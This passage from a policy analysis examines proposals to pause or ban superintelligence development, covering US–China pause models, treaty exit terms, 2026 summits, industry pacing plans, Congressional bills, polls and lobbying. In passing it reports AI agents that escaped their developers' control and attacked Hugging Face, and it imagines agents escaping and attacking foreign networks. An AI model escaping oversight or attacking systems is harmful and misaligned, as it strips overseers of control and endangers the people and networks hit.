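A pause would preserve the United States' lead over China. Gan's figures suggest that this could be a serious obstacle. The more likely the leader is to win a race, the less the follower loses if one starts, and cheating would still give the follower a chance of coming first. If the leader would win 60% of the control, the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. China might therefore want something in return for pausing, such as access to American AI models, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists among the issues the two governments need to address.

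If the two countries instead had equally capable AI, any secret progress would immediately put the cheater ahead, so an agreement could work only if a small lead were not decisive. In Gan's example, if a country needed a 12-month lead to dominate its rival, the agreement would last 12.4 months. If a six-month lead were enough, the agreement could not start. If Kimi K3 closed the gap, a long pause is therefore less likely, unless monitoring is cheap.

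American export controls would lengthen the response window by slowing China's research, though not by much. Reducing the follower's own research speed by a quarter gives the leader another month and a half. Halving diffusion, for example through better protection against theft of AI methods, gives it almost three months. But the controls are also one of the main disputes between the two countries. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety and keep the controls. The two aims are compatible in principle, but China has less reason to cooperate if the agreement leaves the controls in place.

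### Plan A and the end of a pause

The AI Futures Project has described a possible agreement called Plan A. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, companies train models only in audited clusters, and both countries make their research transparent.

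Plan A differs from the draft treaty mainly by letting AI become much more capable before the pause. This would preserve more of the benefits and presumably let researchers use expert-level AI to work on safety, but it would also make cheating more dangerous. In Gan's example, the pause comes earlier, when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems. Gan assumes that research goes ten times as fast with AI that surpasses the best human scientists, so a breakout late in development could leave very little time to respond. A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in the main example. To last that long, Plan A would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or other safeguards.

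A planned end date could make an agreement easier to accept, but development might still be dangerous when the date arrived. Finke looked at how earlier treaties handled this problem, including arms treaties, the Paris climate agreement and the treaties on the ozone layer. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly specified how a single country could leave.

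Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement by four standards, in order of importance:

1. They should track whether AI development has really become safe, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy them on paper.
2. They should leave countries enough control over their own policy that they have little reason to break the agreement.
3. Everyone should be able to tell when the conditions have been met.
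4. Similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

A fixed time limit fully meets the third standard but does badly on the first, because companies that expected the agreement to lapse could spend the time preparing to resume at full speed. A council of safety experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict. One government might care most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, or both might be willing to take more risk than the council. Finke suggests that a council could instead judge progress on a list of specific problems, like the prize problems in mathematics.

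Finke recommends combining the two approaches. The agreement would run for a fixed period and set up a new organisation at the start. At the end of the period, that organisation would specify the conditions for safe development, and countries would raise the limit on training as AI met them. This seems sensible, since nobody can write good conditions today, but it also postpones the hardest dispute. A government that distrusted the new organisation might refuse to join, or might leave just before the organisation set the conditions.

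Finke would let a country withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, mainly if a country outside the agreement had acquired enough chips to train at the limit and was starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. Four months is fairly short, since 72% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required at least that much notice. But open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating, because the other members know at once that they may need to restart.

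### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026 and reached some limited agreements, but none to pause development. When President Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging "views on risks and benefits", according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

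*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. But a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

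Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on one point, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work. Outsiders would also find it very hard to check whether a person had really made a decision.

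Xi's public position is more favourable to an agreement than Trump's, but a country could keep AI "under human control", as Xi asks, and still develop it as fast as possible. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A leader who thinks the risk is small has little reason to give up a lead, so the first payoff table probably describes the present situation better than the second.

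If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, a prompt warning through the incident channel could still stop China from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But the channel would do little to enforce a pause, because a government secretly breaking the agreement would not report itself.

### Do analysts expect a deal?

Most of the analysts who welcome the talks expect modest results. Before the September summit, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Even that would be useful, since a treaty cannot limit frontier models until its members agree on what they are. After the summit, some analysts thought the AI channel might be its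 most important result, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026).

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to talk regularly before an emergency arises. An earlier attempt, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

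There are good reasons to doubt that the talks will lead to a pause soon. Bessent has said that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

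Many Chinese commentators are suspicious too. Asia Times (2026) reports that they said the United States asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If officials in Beijing share that view, they may see a proposed pause as an attempt to stop China just as it catches up.

Gan is more hopeful and concludes that agreements to pause are "hard, but not out of reach". This is a reasonable conclusion, since the model shows that rivals could both gain from a pause without trusting each other. But the model assumes that both governments already see a race as very dangerous. The talks of 2026 provide little evidence that the American government does, and Xi's calls for safety do not show how much he would give up for it.

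### Countries outside the agreement

A pause by the United States and China would stop most frontier development, but other countries could continue. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO. That would leave out Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced AI processors and memory, so members would need at least those two countries' cooperation to keep chips away from countries that refused to join.

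Countries with few chips would advance slowly on their own, though not as slowly as their share of the world's chips suggests. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its speed, so a country with 1% of the leader's research computing power would do research a tenth as fast. It could also start from open-weight models, the best of which have recently been only a few months behind the frontier. An outsider might therefore need several years to become a threat, so outsiders would matter little during an 18-month pause but a great deal during one that lasted decades.

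Companies from member countries could also move their work abroad. Chinese firms already rent computing power in overseas data centres, and the American restrictions of November apply to some of those sites. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world. It could use those relationships to bring more countries into an agreement, or to continue prohibited work outside its borders.

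Finke expects members to press other countries to sign, because a catastrophe would also harm countries that did not cause it. The United States and China could together exert considerable pressure by refusing to supply chips, models and cloud services to countries that did not sign. That pressure would be much weaker if either had reason to protect a partner that stayed outside the agreement.

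## Do governments, companies and voters want a ban?

No country has banned the development of superintelligence, and as of early December 2026 none seems close to doing so. Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, and since September leaders at the biggest laboratories have said they want that too. But President Trump opposes even a slowdown, and the bill in Congress that would impose a ban has little chance of passing.

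### The companies' call for a slower pace

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that he feared what a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had warned after leaving Anthropic that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's head of alignment science had echoed the warning. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI soon agreed with Amodei.

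Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as its own employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
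3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes more and less ambitious versions of the third step. Amodei thinks governments could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing all models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

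A careful company could keep improving its models under all of this, so none of it is a pause. Martin thinks the industry prefers pacing because of a "collective fatalism", the belief that an indefinite pause is not practical because somebody will build the technology sooner or later. The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that premise, since many countries that could have built a bomb never did.

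Trump was the most important dissenter. His administration does not want the United States to lose its lead over China. Senator Bernie Sanders objected for the opposite reason, saying that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes instead of easing off the accelerator.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. The second step faces a legal obstacle, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that this might prevent AI companies from pausing together. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

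Commercial pressure may be a bigger obstacle than the law. Martin thinks each company would slow down only if it had some assurance that its rivals would not take advantage. Their leaders had said similar things before. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if a similar condition were met.

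The companies had also made promises that did not depend on what their rivals did. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes commitments by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or pause work on models they could not make safe, and says none of them has taken meaningful steps to follow through. That is a little harsh on OpenAI, which paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, but only after it had lost control of its agents.

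### Should companies set their own pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An AI company that invited its evaluators in could ask them to leave.

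Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply to work there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud.

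This is a good argument against relying on voluntary evaluators. It is a weaker argument against the whole plan, because Amodei also asks governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies.

A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to demand binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, but they did not ask for a ban or a pause. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The groups describe their demands as a minimum, so they may have asked only for what they thought Congress might pass.

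### The bills to ban superintelligence

Sanders announced on 3 September that he would seek a permanent ban. He was the first prominent American politician to call for one, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

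The bill would forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives these as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader because it included systems that merely match people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Companies could reasonably have feared that this covered models they were already selling.

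The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. That limit is ten times as high as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but still low enough to stop work on frontier systems. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so a president or Congress could prolong it by leaving the department short of staff. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

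People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar say is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the two politicians call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill also has little time left, because it will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

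Sanders accepts that the United States would ultimately need China's cooperation, and his bill would make an international ban official American policy. He points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union despite his hostility to communism. But the American pause would start before any agreement with China.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a UK bill would also ban superintelligence. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that he wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law, so the government is unlikely to adopt a ban soon.

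### The White House accord

As an alternative to legislation, Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September with leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems found.

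The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. It does not limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The same day, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

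The administration has since put some pressure on companies to carry out the accord. The White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable change in what politicians will accept.

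| Proposal | Sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Requires a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models do to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

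The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a slowdown, because the government could use it to control the speed of progress directly. However, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time if Amodei is right about how fast AI is advancing. The MONITOR Act would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but not necessarily from training one and using it internally. Much of the danger of self-improving AI would arise during that training and internal use.

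The FRONTIER Act began with more Republican support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which two Republicans proposed with Trahan as a co-sponsor. That version would have set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

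### International declarations

Other governments have called for stronger controls on AI than Trump has, but their actual requirements are not much stricter. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared in September that AI must stay under human control. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

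In November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Later that month Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks, which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Neither initiative would halt AI development.

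### Restrictions that already bind someone

The US government has already restricted a frontier model without a new law. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order limited who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from building better ones. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration does now. So an administration that wanted to delay a dangerous model could probably do so quickly, at least for a while.

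The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses serious risks and requires the developer to assess and reduce them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict their access to the European market. California has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and the state's governor signed an order in September to implement it faster.

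Some local governments have paused construction of new data centres. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and several counties in Georgia adopted shorter ones. These decisions have more to do with electricity, water and noise than with superintelligence. YouGov (2026) found that many Americans were uncomfortable with data centres nearby. A developer can usually build somewhere else, so local moratoria raise costs and cause delays but do not limit AI training.

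A national moratorium would be harder to avoid. In March, Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026), but like the proposed ban on superintelligence, it has not become law.

### What American voters want

In both February and September 2026, polls found that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, while 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it faster. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question on 24–28 September, and 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay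 and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

Support for stopping depends on how pollsters ask the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September poll that gave adults four options, including stopping and slowing down. Other pollsters described one proposal and asked people to judge it. Common Dreams covers a September survey by the progressive firm Data for Progress, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar plan. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which supports a ban, asked adults about an immediate pause. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by an advocacy group. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October study of voters by the firm Bryson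 Gillette. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) covers a Fox News poll of registered voters that mentioned competition with China.

| Poll | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | What AI companies should do, with four options | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A pause until rules exist, plus a ban on superintelligence | More than two-thirds in favour |
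| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove AI safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Bryson Gillette, October 2026 | Companies building superintelligence | Over half opposed |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they can control it | 82% agree |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% speed |

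Many people choose a middle option when a poll offers one. The Quinnipiac result, less than a third, is probably the best guide to how many would rather halt AI development than slow it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The higher figures are not necessarily wrong, because people who prefer a slowdown might still accept a pause if it were the only proposal. The 82% figure calls for more caution, because some people tend to agree with any statement that sounds reasonable.

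Most of these questions also include a condition, such as proof of safety, so they give little evidence about support for a ban that would stay in force whatever researchers discovered.

Voters are more united about regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup found in 2025 that only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules.

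Politicians have less to gain from public concern about AI than one might expect from the polls. In the Associated Press poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI. Around three-quarters of Democrats thought development was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, whose party controls Congress. Sixty-seven per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but voters can disapprove and still care more about prices or the war with Iran.

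### Money and lobbying

AI companies and their suppliers have committed large sums on the assumption that AI will keep improving. In March, Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) put the combined spending plans of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at $650 billion. That is about 30 times the $21 billion that the Montreal Protocol on ozone was estimated to cost the United States. The comparison is rough, because the data centres could still run existing models under a ban, so not all of the money would be wasted.

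But investors are paying for more than existing models. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, though Altman delayed its stock market listing over safety concerns. AI stocks fell after the September calls for a slowdown. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a government that halted development might have to accept a recession.

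The industry also spends money on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

Companies that support regulation still try to shape it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. If so, Karpf was right to worry about letting companies design their own rules.

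### Would a serious accident change the politics?

Disasters have often helped to pass bills that legislatures were already considering. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans because its maker had used a poisonous solvent. Congress had been arguing over a stronger drug law since 1933, and it passed one in 1938. In 1962 a bill to tighten the rules on medicines was making little progress until Americans learned of the thalidomide disaster abroad. Both houses then passed it unanimously.

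The 1938 law made companies show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and the 1962 law made them show that the drugs worked, but neither law banned a whole technology. In AI, the closest equivalent would be the approval system in the MONITOR Act.

Nuclear accidents have sometimes led to a ban, but countries have responded very differently. After the Fukushima meltdowns in Japan in 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and closed the last in 2023. It already had a powerful anti-nuclear movement and could use other sources of electricity. Japan eventually stopped all its reactors but began restarting some in 2015. China suspended approvals for new plants for more than a year, then went on building them.

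A near miss can also lead rivals to cooperate. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They continued to test underground and to build nuclear weapons.

Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack when they proposed new rules. Martin thinks it also contributed to a broader shift in public opinion, but the polls show little sign of one. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in September as in February, though the figures come from different pollsters. Quinnipiac found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September that 53% did.

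Nobody was hurt in that attack, so an accident that killed many people would probably have a much larger effect. Such an accident could make a pause or a licensing law possible within weeks, especially since members of Congress have already drafted the bills. A lasting ban would be less certain, because public alarm might fade before other countries agreed to stop.

The response would also depend on whom people blamed. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. If terrorists used a model to make a pathogen, Congress might restrict open-weight models and leave frontier development alone. If a Chinese model caused the disaster, some American politicians would demand a treaty, while others would argue that the United States had to move faster.
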